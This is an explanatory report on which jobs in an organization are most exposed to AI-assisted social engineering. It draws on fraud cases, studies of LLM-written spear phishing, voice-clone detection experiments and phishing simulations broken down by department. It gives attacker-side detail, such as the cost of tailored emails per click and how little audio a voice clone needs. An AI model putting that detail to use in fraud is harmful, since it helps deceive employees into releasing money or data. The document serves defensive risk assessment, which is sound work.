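# Which Roles in an Organization Are Most Vulnerable to AI-Enabled Social Engineering

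## What makes a job a weak point

Social engineering is the practice of deceiving or pressuring a person into an action that serves an attacker, such as giving up a password, changing the bank details on an invoice, or letting a stranger take control of a computer. Fraudsters and spies used this method for centuries, according to *Social Engineering (security)*, an overview from IEEE, the engineers' professional body. It became prominent in computer security in the 1990s and 2000s, as practitioners saw that attackers could get into well-defended systems by deceiving people who already had access. It is still common. Unit 42's *Anatomy of an Attack*, a case report from the incident response team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that 36% of the team's cases began with social engineering.

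Some official definitions are narrower. Two definitions in the *social engineering* entry of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary cover only tricking someone into revealing information, such as a password. Defenders need the wider definition because an accounts clerk can be tricked into wiring money to a fraudster without revealing any information.

Phishing is social engineering by message, usually to obtain a login or get software installed. The sender poses as "a legitimate business or reputable person", according to one definition that NIST lists, and the message often leads to a copy of a real login page. The lure is the story and wording of the message, such as a claim that an invoice is unpaid or a mailbox is almost full. TechTarget's *What are social engineering attacks* defines spear phishing as phishing tailored to a specific individual or organization.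 Unlike a bulk phishing message, which could go to anyone, a spear phishing message might name the recipient's manager and a project the two of them are working on.

Voice phishing is social engineering by telephone or voice message, with or without a cloned voice. A live caller can answer questions and adjust the story when the other person hesitates. A deepfake is AI-made audio or video that imitates a real person. According to JPMorganChase's blog post *AI is making social engineering easier than ever* (2026), widely available tools can clone voices and tailor messages in minutes, which once took specialist skill.

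Social engineering does not require AI. In *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's personal data*, the security journalist Whittaker (2026) writes that the top voice-phishing groups do not use AI, though it may help less skilled attackers get started. Defenders therefore have to look at what a job lets a deceived person do, whatever technology the attacker used.

### One fraud from first contact to loss

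In a recent New York case, prosecutors describe this sequence carried out with AI. They accuse three people of taking about $129 million from companies around the world. The charges appear in the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), where "super intelligence" means what most people call AI. Police in Spain and the United Kingdom arrested the three between June and September 2026. No court has convicted them on these charges. What follows is the prosecutors' account, mostly as the Associated Press summarized it in ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026).

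The group often began by emailing someone in a company's accounting department. The email appeared to come from the chief executive and asked for help with a confidential transaction. The first employee to act was the recipient who went along with the request instead of reporting it.

The group then made a phone or video call, using AI to mimic the chief executive's voice and sometimes face. To the employee, the call seemed to prove the caller's identity, but it came from the same people who had sent the email.

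The supposed chief executive then told the employee to contact a lawyer at a major firm. Another member of the group was ready to play the lawyer, and prosecutors say that one defendant worked from a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". The fake lawyer told the employee to wire large sums to accounts abroad. The loss then depended on whoever could release a payment. Depending on the company, that might be the same employee or a colleague who had heard neither voice and saw only a payment request. Once the money had been sent, the group converted it to cryptocurrency, and the company could do little about it.

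The whole scheme relied on impersonating the chief executive, who did nothing at any step. Protecting the people attackers imitate is a different task from protecting those they deceive. The two groups can overlap, though. The US attorney's statement refers to deceived "corporate executives", so some of those who sent money may have held senior posts.

In *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*, a post on the site of a British technology advisory firm, Heaton (2026) argues that the fraud worked because the payment process allowed a convincing voice to authorize a payment, so the fakes did not have to be perfect. The second voice, in Heaton's view, was there to keep anyone from checking. This is one adviser's interpretation of an indictment, but it fits the sequence of events. The employee could have ended the call and rung the chief executive on a number already on file (a call-back check), and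 the company could have required two people to authorize the transfer (dual approval).

### Four things that "weak point" can mean

The term "weak point" can refer to any of four quantities, and a job can be high on one but low on the others.

A role's vulnerability depends on four factors. Targeting is how often attackers go after people in the role. Susceptibility is the probability that a person complies with a given deceptive request. The third factor is the chance that the mistake takes effect before anything stops it, which depends on controls the employee may never see. The fourth is the harm, which depends on the role's reach, meaning what an attacker can do once a person in the role has complied.

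The theft at Odido, a Dutch telephone company, shows that a job need not be powerful to be a weak point. In February 2026 a man posing as a colleague from the IT department called Odido's customer service, and the thieves went on to steal the data of some 6.2 million people, according to NL Times' *Voice of fake IT employee links Dutch criminals to Odido hack* (2026). In the police account in Hart van Nederland's *Herken jij deze stem?* (2026), the caller used so much internal terminology that the employee believed he was a colleague, entered a username and password on a copied login page, and then passed on the verification code. In an earlier account, from sources of the Dutch broadcaster NOS in Security Management's *Odido hack begon met phishingmail en neptelefoontjes van ict afdeling*, the thieves collected passwords by email and then phoned several employees to get them to approve a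 login. In both accounts the people deceived worked in customer service, which few organizations would count among their most powerful posts, but their accounts gave access to the records of millions of customers.

The employee most likely to click is not necessarily the one whose mistake would cost the most, as an example with invented probabilities shows. Suppose a warehouse worker complies with one deceptive request in five, and the worker's account opens little more than the shift schedule, so cleaning up costs $2,000. Each attempt on that worker then costs the company $400 on average. Suppose an accounts clerk complies with only one request in fifty, and the bank or a colleague stops three of every four payments that result. If a payment that gets through costs $4.6 million, roughly what Heaton reports for a Massachusetts mutual fund company in the New York case, each attempt on the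 clerk costs $23,000 on average. A company that trained whoever clicked most would therefore spend its training budget on the warehouse worker, even though attempts on the clerk cost it far more.

### Expected yearly loss

The four quantities, together with the number of people in the role, combine into one estimate:

expected yearly loss = people × attempts per person per year × probability of complying × probability the action takes effect × harm

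Multiplying the first two terms gives the number of attempts on the role in a year. Multiplying that by the two probabilities gives the number that succeed, and multiplying again by harm gives the yearly loss in money.

The structure comes from FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a method for quantifying cyber risk. At its simplest, FAIR multiplies how often a loss occurs by how large it is, as TechTarget's *Using the FAIR model to quantify cyber-risk* explains. Center for Internet Security's *FAIR* breaks the frequency of loss into the number of attempts and the percentage of attempts that become losses. That percentage is called "vulnerability" there and "susceptibility" in the current standard, the FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025). It combines the employee's decision with everything that happens afterwards. When comparing jobs, it is better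 to separate the two because the remedies differ. Training may change whether a clerk believes a caller, but it doesn't fix a payment system that lets a clerk send $5 million alone.

The number of people depends on who holds the permission, and job titles are a poor guide to that. In the Unit 42 case, an attacker posed as employees and persuaded several help desks, the staff who restore access for employees locked out of their accounts, to reset passwords and register new login devices. Those desks included payroll, IT and HR shared services, so counting only the IT help desk would have missed the others. The right source for the count is the system that manages accounts and permissions, checked against a staff list that includes contractors.

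Evidence on attempts comes from mail filters, phone records, staff reports and published cases. Mail filters count email well but don't capture telephone calls. Published cases show which jobs attackers choose. The New York indictment involved accounting staff, and *IT help-desk vishing tricks executives into handing over Microsoft 365 access* (Markovic, 2026) describes calls to executives from fake IT support. Such cases seldom show how many people in other jobs received the same call, so they are weak evidence about rates. The job itself also creates exposure, since recruiters and buyers have to open messages from strangers. *MORPHEUS* (2025), a review of research on human factors in security, cites evidence that employees who regularly receive outside email are more vulnerable to spear phishing. But "more vulnerable" could mean that these employees receive more attacks or that they believe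 more of them, and applying the formula requires knowing which.

The usual evidence for how likely employees are to comply is the phishing simulation, a harmless fake attack that an organization sends to its own staff. Results are usually reported as a click rate, the share of recipients who follow the link. Differences between departments are easy to misread because the click rate depends on the lure as much as on the recipients. The literature review in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) finds that clicking is concentrated in a subset of users, but also that it varies with role and context, and that susceptibility depends on the situation and the organization as well as on stable traits. The review treats how a person's susceptibility changes over repeated and varied attempts as an open question. Email results are also a poor guide to behavior on the telephone, since an employee who never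 clicks a bad link may still help a polite caller who knows the company's jargon.

The probability that the action takes effect is the chance that harm follows once the employee has complied. Controls determine this probability, so the best evidence comes from testing them. A company can send a harmless test request to change a supplier's bank details through its own process and see whether anyone stops it. At Odido the password alone was apparently not enough, since the thieves also needed an employee to get them past a second check. Phishing-resistant authentication, such as a hardware key, gives the user no code to hand over and does not work on a fake site, so on the police account the same mistake would probably have done no harm.

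Speed of detection is also part of this factor, because a control that catches an attack after the money or data has left doesn't prevent the loss. In the payroll case, the attacker redirected salaries to other bank accounts, and the activity looked normal because the logins were valid. The company found out only when employees complained of missing pay, weeks after the suspicious changes began. Odido learned of its data theft from the hackers, according to NL Times.

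Harm is best estimated from the role's payment limits, the records its account can open and the other accounts it can unlock. Past losses help to set the scale. According to Heaton, a British technology company lost about $11.5 million, a pet food maker in Florida $5.2 million and a hospital system in Missouri a little under $5 million. These losses come from a large federal case, and smaller frauds rarely make the news, so treating $5 million as the normal cost of a deceived accounts clerk would overstate the risk for most firms. Losses also go beyond the stolen money. The Center for Internet Security separates primary losses, such as lost productivity and the work of responding, from secondary ones, such as fines and damage to reputation. After a theft of customer data, the secondary losses may be larger. If a role can do several kinds of damage, each needs its own entry in the assessment,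 because a clerk who can both pay invoices and read personnel files may face different attempts and different controls for each.

### Where the multiplication misleads

A role can be a weak point even if everyone in it is careful, provided that enough people hold it and the attacker needs only one of them to comply. An attacker who fails with one employee can try another. Microsoft's *Help on the line* (2026) describes an intrusion in which a caller posing as IT support failed with two employees and then persuaded a third to grant remote access. If each employee has a 10% chance of complying, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of three complies is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. With ten employees, it is 65%.

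The formula can also overcount. Suppose a single lure goes to 40 people, each with a 5% chance of complying. On average two of them comply, and the chance that at least one does is 87%. If the first mistake gives the attacker everything the role can reach, a second adds little, yet the formula counts both in full. For a shared customer database, it is more accurate to count each campaign once and use 87% as the probability for the whole group. For payments, the formula works better as it is, because every fraudulent transfer is a new loss.

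Attempts are also not independent. Unit 42 notes that attackers often call a help desk several times just to learn which identity questions it asks, so a failed call can make the next one more likely to succeed. Expected loss is also an average, so a figure of $50,000 a year may describe a $1 million loss once in twenty years, which a bank can absorb but a small manufacturer perhaps cannot.

### The job and its procedures

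All of these factors describe a job and the arrangements around it. Only one partly involves personal carelessness, and the organization contributes to that one too. *MORPHEUS* cites a finding that full-time workers were less susceptible than adjuncts, which may have as much to do with how an employer treats its temporary staff as with the staff themselves.

Odido alerted its employees to a possible scam after the first call from the fake IT colleague raised the alarm, according to Hart van Nederland's *Nederlandse criminelen zaten waarschijnlijk achter megahack Odido* (2026). Another call succeeded the next day, 6 February. A more suspicious agent might have hung up, but the caller could have tried another agent, whose job would also have been to help whoever rang.

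## Work out what AI changes and whom it reaches

To write a phishing email for one particular employee, an attacker used to have to look the employee up, find a project or a colleague to mention, and compose a message that fitted. Because this took time, attackers had reason to save spear phishing for people whose mistakes would be lucrative and to send everyone else the same generic email, such as a notice about a full mailbox. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can do the research and the writing for a few cents. If the resulting emails work, AI raises two terms of the loss formula, the number of attempts and the probability of complying.

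### A test on 7,741 university employees

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a phishing simulation on 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, including researchers, administrators, technicians and working students. The team started with email addresses, as an outsider would, and found public information on the web about 4,010 of the employees. For each of these people, language models summarized the top search results in a short profile, picked a plausible sender from a prepared list and wrote a tailored email. Most of the emails concerned university business, such as an invitation to a conference.

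The team sent AI-written spear phishing to 3,310 people. A senior researcher wrote 100 tailored emails by hand, allowing five minutes to research and two to write each one. Everyone else received one of two generic emails, a human-written message about a password or an AI-written invitation to a staff survey.

The click rate was 4.1% for the generic human email and 3.7% for the generic AI email, so AI gave no advantage, at least with these two lures. For spear phishing, the click rate was 10.0% for AI emails and 24.2% for human emails. The human rate is based on 24 clicks from 99 delivered emails, so the true rate could plausibly be from 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above the AI rate.

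Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI tailoring almost triples the click rate. That probably overstates it, because the spear phishing went only to people with public information, while most of the generic emails went to people without any, who clicked less. The team had foreseen the problem and sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information. The appendix gives their results, here as shares of delivered emails:

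| Public information about the recipient | AI spear phishing | Generic AI email | Generic human email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 7 of 92 (7.6%) | 3 of 91 (3.3%) |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 6 of 83 (7.2%) | 6 of 98 (6.1%) |
| High | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 5 of 89 (5.6%) | 5 of 94 (5.3%) |
| Low, medium and high together | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 18 of 264 (6.8%) | 14 of 283 (4.9%) |
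| None found | not sent | 47 of 1,471 (3.2%) | 65 of 1,635 (4.0%) |

(The 10.0% quoted above counts clicks per email sent, which is why it is slightly lower than the 10.4% here.)

Among people with publicly available information, 32 of the 547 who received a generic email clicked (5.9%). AI tailoring multiplied that click rate by about 1.8, though anything from 1.25 to 2.5 is plausible because the comparison group had only 32 clicks. The effect is real, and a defender estimating how much AI tailoring raises susceptibility to email should start from 1.8.

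### Why the most visible people clicked least

The people with the longest profiles clicked about half as often as everyone else, even though more public information gives the AI more to work with.

Czybik and colleagues blame the language models. When the AI had few facts about someone, it reused them, and the email stayed short and concrete. When it had many, it paraphrased, dropped details and drifted off the subject. The team supports this by counting the words shared by the source text, the profile and the email.

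In both the low and the high group, 10 of 183 people clicked on a generic email. If well-documented people were simply more careful, they would have clicked less on these emails too. This favors the authors' view that something went wrong with the tailored emails themselves, although ten clicks per group is weak evidence.

The word counts are less convincing. The overlap between source text and profile fell most sharply between the low and medium groups, which clicked at nearly the same rate. The typical share of profile words that appeared in the email was 17% in the high group and 18% in the other two, and a difference that small can hardly halve a click rate. Another possible explanation is that well-known academics have learned to ignore conference invitations from strangers, since they probably get plenty of them. The generic emails can't rule this out, because a password notice wouldn't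 reveal that habit. Sending well-known people emails built from deliberately short profiles would help separate the two explanations.

Neither explanation justifies treating visible staff as safe. If the cause was weak models, better ones will remove the protection, and in a small trial the team found that ChatGPT already produced better profiles than the models in the experiment. If the cause was habit, visible staff are protected only against the kinds of message they see often. The more useful finding for a defender is that a thin public profile was enough to make tailoring work.

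The study covers only one university, and the staff had received a warning and training material a week before the first phishing email, which probably lowered the click rates. The team also used small models that ran on its own hardware, and stronger models would probably have done better. On the other hand, the team put its server on the spam filter's approved list, so every email skipped the filter. When the team exposed 3,949 of its emails to the filter, it flagged only one, which suggests that skipping it had little effect. A click is also only the start of an attack, and the experiment did not measure how many people would have typed in a password.

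### A smaller study with much higher rates

In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers, split at random into four groups of about 25. The click rate was 12% for an adapted spam email, 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked and sometimes edited.

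On these figures the AI matched the experts, but at Braunschweig it did much worse than a human writer. The models may explain part of the difference, since Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, leading commercial models of 2024. But the human-written emails in their study were also weaker. The Braunschweig researcher wrote a separate email for each person, while the experts in the smaller study used one message about a research project broad enough to suit many fields. A formatting error also changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and 72% of those recipients clicked. That leaves about 5 clicks among the other 13, or 38%. With groups this small, a measured 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 71%, so the study cannot show that AI and experts are equally good.

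The difference in overall rates is due more to the participants than to AI. Even the untailored spam in the Heiding study did about three times as well as the generic emails at Braunschweig. Heiding and colleagues recruited people through flyers and university mailing lists, offered them $5, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. These volunteers had good reason to open the emails, whereas the Braunschweig staff had instructions to delete anything suspicious. The volunteers had also stated their institution and field, which helped the AI find the right person, and it gathered correct and sufficient information in 88% of cases. An ordinary company's rate will probably depend heavily on what its staff are used to receiving, so neither 10% nor 54% is a reliable forecast.

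Neither study ranks corporate roles. Heiding and colleagues recorded their volunteers' fields (28% were in technology and computer science, 25% in life sciences and healthcare) but did not compare them, and groups of 25 would have been too small for a comparison. The university's personnel council required Czybik and colleagues to keep clicks anonymous to protect employees from reprisals. Their paper's closest comparison of jobs comes from two earlier simulations at the university, in which 5.3% of scientific staff and 7.0% of non-scientific staff clicked. Each group received a different lure, so the gap may have nothing to do with their jobs.

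### What personalization costs

Both teams measured the cost of tailoring emails. The Braunschweig team prepared 4,010 emails in about 50 hours on one graphics processor for roughly $120, or three cents per email. Heiding and colleagues paid about four cents per email for the AI and estimated another cent for the internet domains that senders need to get past spam filters. When two of them did the same work by hand for four targets, it took an average of 34 minutes per target. At that pace, a person can prepare about 70 emails in a 40-hour week.

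The low price of the AI emails more than makes up for their lower click rate. At $0.03 an email and a click rate of 10%, each click costs the attacker about 30 cents. The Braunschweig researcher needed seven minutes per email. Even at the global average wage that Heiding and colleagues use, $2.25 an hour, each click from the handwritten emails costs about $1.08. At the US average of $34.55 an hour, it costs nearly $17.

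Heiding and colleagues estimate that building such a system takes 260 hours of an engineer's time, or about $16,000, and that the attacker breaks even at 2,832, 9,878 or 45,860 targets, depending on how many clicks turn into money. These estimates are rough because the team borrowed its conversion rates from legitimate online marketing, assumed an average payoff of $136 per victim, and left out the time it takes to turn a click into cash. That payoff fits fraud against individuals much better than fraud against an accounts department. An attacker who hopes for a $5 million transfer could always justify 34 minutes of research, so cheaper tailoring changes least for the richest targets. It matters more for the accounts clerk at a small firm, and for employees whose access has some value to an attacker, but not enough to have justified half an hour of research.

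Defenders can use the same technology to stop more attempts. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet classify 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones, and it flagged about 97% of the phishing emails and none of the legitimate ones. They estimated that screening 1,000 emails would cost $3 to $9, depending on the model. But 18 legitimate emails are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A filter that wrongly flagged as many as 15% of genuine messages, too many for any company to accept, could still have passed that test by luck.

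### Cloned voices

A voice the employee knows is the telephone equivalent of a tailored email. Experiments on cloned voices test separately whether the clone sounds like the right person and whether it sounds like a machine.

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington and colleagues (2025) tested how closely clones resemble real speakers. They played listeners two voices in succession, each saying something different, and asked whether both belonged to the same person, without mentioning that some voices might be AI. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports that listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time. Tang (2026), in *VIPBench*, found clones less convincing. Across 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on recordings of 100 public figures, listeners who heard a clone paired with a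 real recording judged the two to be different people 41% of the time. Clones therefore passed as the real speaker in 59% to 80% of comparisons in these tests, and the rate presumably depends on the cloning tool and the speaker. Either rate is high enough to be useful to an attacker who can make several calls.

Participants in the Barrington study correctly judged whether a voice was artificial only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The survey also describes a large experiment in English and Mandarin in which listeners caught about 73% of deepfakes, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. Knowing the speaker may not help either. According to the literature review in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), most studies find accuracies between 60% and 80%, but students who heard a clone of a professor they knew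 identified it correctly only 37% of the time. This result is the closest to an employee hearing a clone of the boss's voice, but it comes from a single experiment with one voice.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used the opening lines of scam calls instead of neutral sentences. Its 22 participants classified 16 clips and were right 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The AI voices were stock voices that imitated nobody in particular. The study used only two of them and two human speakers, so the low score may reflect those four voices more than listeners in general. Most participants took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. They relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, which the AI clips also contained. An employee who listens for these signs will still believe some fake callers and will hang up on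 some genuine colleagues.

All the tests of whether people can detect an artificial voice asked them to listen for one. An employee who answers the phone is thinking about the request, so employees are probably worse at detecting fakes at work than people were in the laboratory. But an employee who believes the voice may still refuse the request. None of these experiments asked listeners to do anything for the caller, so their percentages shouldn't be used in the loss formula as probabilities of complying.

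### Whom a clone imitates and whom it deceives

Cloning a voice takes very little audio. Jessica Barker, who runs a British security consultancy, says in *Deepfakes attacks on the rise* (Page, 2026) that 12 seconds is enough for a very convincing clone and that even five can work. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) repeats a claim that three seconds can produce an "85% voice match", but a match score doesn't measure what share of listeners would be deceived.

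Executives are easy to imitate because their interviews, conference talks and investor calls supply hours of clear recordings. Gartner's *Why CIOs Can’t Ignore the Rising Tide of Deepfake Attacks* (2025) also lists executives' photos and social media accounts among the material most open to misuse in impersonation. But if a few seconds of audio are enough to clone a voice, a voicemail greeting would do for almost anyone. Executives stand out because other people act on what they say, so the risk from a cloned chief executive falls mainly on the staff who take instructions from one by phone, such as finance managers and executive assistants. Deleting the recordings would be hopeless, and a rule that lets those employees call back to confirm an instruction would protect them better anyway.

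A voice clone adds much less when the employee has never met the person being impersonated. The man who phoned Odido posed as an IT colleague, and any confident voice would have worked. Video impersonation is even rarer as a routine method, and Barker says attackers usually reserve it for specific, high-value targets.

### What security chiefs report

Gartner, a research and advisory company, surveyed 297 senior security leaders between March and May 2026. Gibson (2026) reports in *Social engineering with deepfakes on the rise* that 41% said their organization had faced at least one social engineering incident involving a deepfake on an audio call with an employee in the previous 12 months, and 36% reported one on a video call. Email attacks were still far more common, with 79% reporting phishing or a related fraud, while 58% reported voice or text-message phishing.

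In Gartner's 2025 survey of 302 security leaders, 43% reported an audio incident and 37% a video one. The small drop from earlier figures is well within sampling error, so the share of affected organizations probably stayed about the same, and the survey does not support the headlines about a rise. The number of attacks on each organization could still have grown, because the survey counts a company once whether it had one incident or a hundred.

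Other weaknesses come from asking people what they noticed. Hinton (2026) points out in *Four In Ten CISOs Have Met A Deepfake On A Work Call* that attempts staff detected count the same as ones that succeeded. The count omits deepfakes that nobody recognized, and the scam-call experiment suggests that some of the reported ones were ordinary human callers. The wording of the question also matters. In another survey, which Palmer (2026) covers in *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns*, three quarters of security leaders reported a "suspected" deepfake incident, nearly twice Gartner's figure for audio. The Gartner percentages are good evidence that deepfake calls are no longer unusual, but they don't show the number of attempts per person or which employees took the calls.

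### Which terms of the formula rise, and for which jobs

Of the things AI changes, the number of attempts probably rises most, and that increase reaches furthest down the organization. Anyone with a work email address and a line or two on a public page can now be targeted individually at low cost, including project staff, administrators, buyers and recruiters as well as directors. The evidence for this increase is the low cost, since nobody has yet counted AI-tailored emails by the recipient's job. A company should therefore check its own mail and staff reports for an increase before assuming a number.

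The probability that a target complies rises less, and unevenly. For email, the Braunschweig results suggest that AI makes people with some public information about 1.8 times as likely to comply. Nearly half of that university's staff had no public information the AI could use, and its generic email to them did no better than a human's. For calls, the increase should be largest in jobs where people act on spoken instructions from someone whose voice they know, but no experiment here measures it.

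Attackers' use of AI has little effect on the remaining terms. A clerk's payment limit and the rule about a second signature are the same whether the voice on the phone is real or cloned. Speed could become an exception. Gartner predicts that by 2027 AI agents will halve the time it takes to exploit a hijacked account, which would leave defenders less time to undo a mistake. A company can test its own response time now, whether or not the forecast proves right.

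If AI multiplies the expected loss for every job by the same factor, their ranking doesn't change. In the earlier invented example, each attempt on the warehouse worker cost the company $400 on average and each attempt on the accounts clerk $23,000. Multiplying both by 1.8 gives $720 and $41,400. The worker would rank above the clerk only if AI multiplied the worker's expected loss by a factor more than 57 times as large as the clerk's. A much smaller difference could change the order of jobs with similar expected losses, for instance if one takes payment instructions by phone and the other accepts them only through a purchasing system.

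## Read phishing results by job function

Evidence on how susceptibility differs between jobs comes from ordinary phishing simulations, several of which break their results down by department. The ranking of departments depends on the email, so the department that clicked most in one simulation may not be the one that most needs protection.

### One hospital, two rankings

*Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions* (Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono, 2025) reports on two phishing simulations run on 7,044 staff accounts at a German university hospital in January and May 2024. It divides the staff into four groups: medical staff, nursing and functional staff (who work more at the bedside), administration and IT, and everyone else, including technicians, cleaners and kitchen workers.

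For January, the team wrote 12 emails about either the payroll system or the recipient's email account. They split each staff group at random into 12 parts, one for each email. Every group got the same mix of emails, so differences between groups can't come from some getting easier ones. Each email linked to a copy of the hospital's login page. The team recorded the login interaction rate, the share of recipients who typed something into the username and password fields and clicked "Login".

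In May everyone received the same lure, a voucher for the hospital cafeteria. Most of the emails carried a warning or another protection that the team was testing. The 587 people who received the plain version are the ones to compare with the January recipients.

| Staff group | January, 12 emails about payroll or email accounts | May, one email about a cafeteria voucher |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing and functional | 29.0% of 2,700 | 12.9% of about 225 |
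| Medical | 25.8% of 1,199 | 17.0% of about 100 |
| Other | 24.2% of 1,943 | 24.1% of about 162 |
| Administration and IT | 23.3% of 1,199 | 12.0% of about 100 |

In January, nursing staff were the most likely to use the fake login page. Their rate was clearly higher than the rates for other staff and for administration and IT, and less clearly higher than the rate for medical staff. In May, the nursing rate fell by more than half, to third place, while the rate for other staff hardly changed and was now the highest. Chance is unlikely to explain the 11-point gap between nursing and other staff in May. It could easily explain the order of the three groups below other staff, because a group of 100 people with a measured rate of 12% may have a true rate between 7% and 20%.

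The hospital was the same in both months, so the most likely cause is the email. A cafeteria voucher may appeal more to some staff than to others. The May email also displayed its full web address, which gave careful readers a clue that the January emails hid behind the words "click here". Learning from the January exercise is a less likely cause. Nearly as many of the other staff as nurses had seen the explanation of the exercise that followed the fake login page, yet the other staff's rate did not improve in May.

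Even within January, the email mattered more than the recipient's job. Of those sent the least effective of the 12 emails, 18.2% used the login page, compared with 39.7% for the most effective. That gap of 21.5 percentage points was larger than the 5.7-point gap between the highest and lowest staff groups.

Different emails also worked on different groups. Mentioning payroll instead of an email account raised the rate by 9.8 points among medical staff and 8.1 among the other staff, but had no clear effect on the remaining two groups. Greeting people by name helped only with nursing staff, by 6.2 points. A threat to close an account worked better than the offer of a new one on every group except medical staff, and timing and urgency also affected only some groups. Because half of the emails were about payroll, the results give a rough estimate of what a simulation with a single subject would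 have found. Medical and nursing staff would have tied at about 31% with payroll emails alone, while account emails alone would have made nursing staff look clearly worse, at 27% against 21% for medical staff.

### Sales, finance and production

*Different Seas, Different Phishes* (Braun, Hörnemann et al., 2025) analyzed 68,742 emails that a commercial provider delivered to 36 organizations, mostly in German-speaking countries. The click rate was 14% in sales and marketing, 9% in production and operations, and 7% in finance and administration.

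Those percentages rest on much less data than the size of the study suggests. Only 14 of the organizations supplied results by department, which leaves 7,755 emails, of which 562 went to sales and marketing and 714 to finance and administration. The order also changes with the kind of campaign. Some links led to a page that asked for data such as a password, and others did not. Subtracting the first kind from the totals gives the left-hand column here:

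| Department group | Clicked, page did not ask for data | Clicked, page asked for data | Submitted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and marketing | 59 of 334 (17.7%) | 18 of 228 (7.9%) | 7 of 228 (3.1%) |
| Production and operations | 269 of 2,823 (9.5%) | 327 of 3,656 (8.9%) | 160 of 3,656 (4.4%) |
| Finance and administration | 23 of 462 (5.0%) | 24 of 252 (9.5%) | 9 of 252 (3.6%) |

Sales and marketing's lead comes entirely from campaigns in which nobody could have given away a password. When the page asked for data, finance and administration clicked most, and sales and marketing submitted data least. Braun and colleagues found none of these last differences significant, so they could be due to chance. The study therefore gives no reason to think that sales staff hand over passwords more readily than finance and administration staff do.

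Differences between the emails probably explain the change. Across all 36 organizations, messages offering something the reader shouldn't miss had a click rate of 12%, compared with 3% for warnings about a compromised account. Most of those warnings were in campaigns that asked for data. Braun and colleagues suggest that sales staff click more because their work requires them to be open to outsiders offering opportunities. This fits evidence in *MORPHEUS* that employees who are used to outside email are less likely to find an external message suspicious.

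Sales and marketing staff may click more simply because they open more of their mail. They opened 53% of the emails, while finance and administration staff opened only 22%. Among those who opened the email, 26% of sales and marketing staff clicked, compared with 30% in finance and administration and 31% in production and operations, so sales staff don't appear more gullible than their colleagues once they are reading a message. A company can hardly train them to read less of their mail. The open rates are a crude measure, though, because the provider counted an email as opened when a hidden image loaded, and mail software can block that image or load it automatically.

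The 14% and the 7% also call for caution because these emails, unlike the hospital's, were not assigned at random, so the departments may have received different lures at different companies. The study's significance test treats each email as an independent trial, but people in one campaign share a lure and an employer. Sales and marketing's click rate averaged 16% per campaign with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so a few unusual campaigns could have produced much of the difference.

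### What pooled departments hide

The Braun study doesn't report a separate click rate for HR staff. The 14 organizations named and divided their departments differently, so the researchers merged them into three broad groups. The finance and administration group includes HR. The production and operations group includes IT, research, manufacturing, and any department that had no counterpart elsewhere.

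An average like this can hide a large difference within the group. As a made-up example, suppose HR received 114 of the 714 emails sent to finance and administration and clicked on 17 of them (15%), while the rest of the group clicked on 30 of the other 600 (5%). The total would be the 47 clicks that Braun and colleagues counted, and the group would still look like the safest of the three.

The hospital study has the same problem for a different reason. To protect staff privacy, the researchers wanted at least 100 people in each part of each group, or 1,200 per group. Administration and IT had only 746, so they added people from the "other" group, who made up about 38% of the nominal "administration and IT" group. If the transferred staff behaved like the rest of their old group, the real administration and IT staff had a login interaction rate of about 23% in January but only 5% in May.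 The May estimate amounts to about three logins by 62 people, so it is little more than a guess, but it shows how far a pooled figure can be from the rate for a specific job function. Even a perfect correction would not separate administrative staff from IT staff, though an IT administrator's password usually gives access to far more than a secretary's.

### Technical staff, shop staff and managers

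Technical staff can be about as likely as other employees to click on a phishing email, or more likely. *Insight from a large-scale phishing study* (Connor, 2022) reports on a simulation that the security company F-Secure ran on 82,402 people at four organizations. Two of the four had separate departments for IT and for DevOps, the staff who build and run software systems. ITPro's *IT staff fail phishing tests more often than non-technical workers* identifies them as a finance company and a retailer. At the finance company, 24% of IT staff and 26% of DevOps staff clicked, compared with 25% overall. At the retailer, 21% of IT staff and 30% of DevOps staff clicked, compared with 11% overall.

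These numbers come from a vendor, and the comparison covers only two organizations, however many people took part. Connor gives no head counts for the technical departments, so readers can't tell how much of the retailer's gap is due to chance. Braun and colleagues cite a simulation at a Thai bank in which the technology departments did better than the rest. Together, the results are enough to reject the assumption that technical staff are safe, but they don't show that technical staff are worse.

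*Human-Centered Phishing Detection* (Pavlica, 2025), a master's thesis from Tallinn, is weaker evidence for the same view. Pavlica sent 430 simulated phishing emails at four companies, and 46% of the recipients clicked. The comparison of roles covers only the 108 people who answered a survey. Among them, 21% of the 19 IT staff, 42% of the 12 managers and 48% of the 77 others clicked, but the differences were not statistically significant.

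The test could still have missed a large difference between roles. With four clicks among 19 people, the true rate for IT staff could be anything from about 9% to 43%. The rates are also doubtful because Pavlica describes them as the product of a model adjusted to reflect the expectation that IT staff are more resilient. The low rate for IT may partly reflect that assumption.

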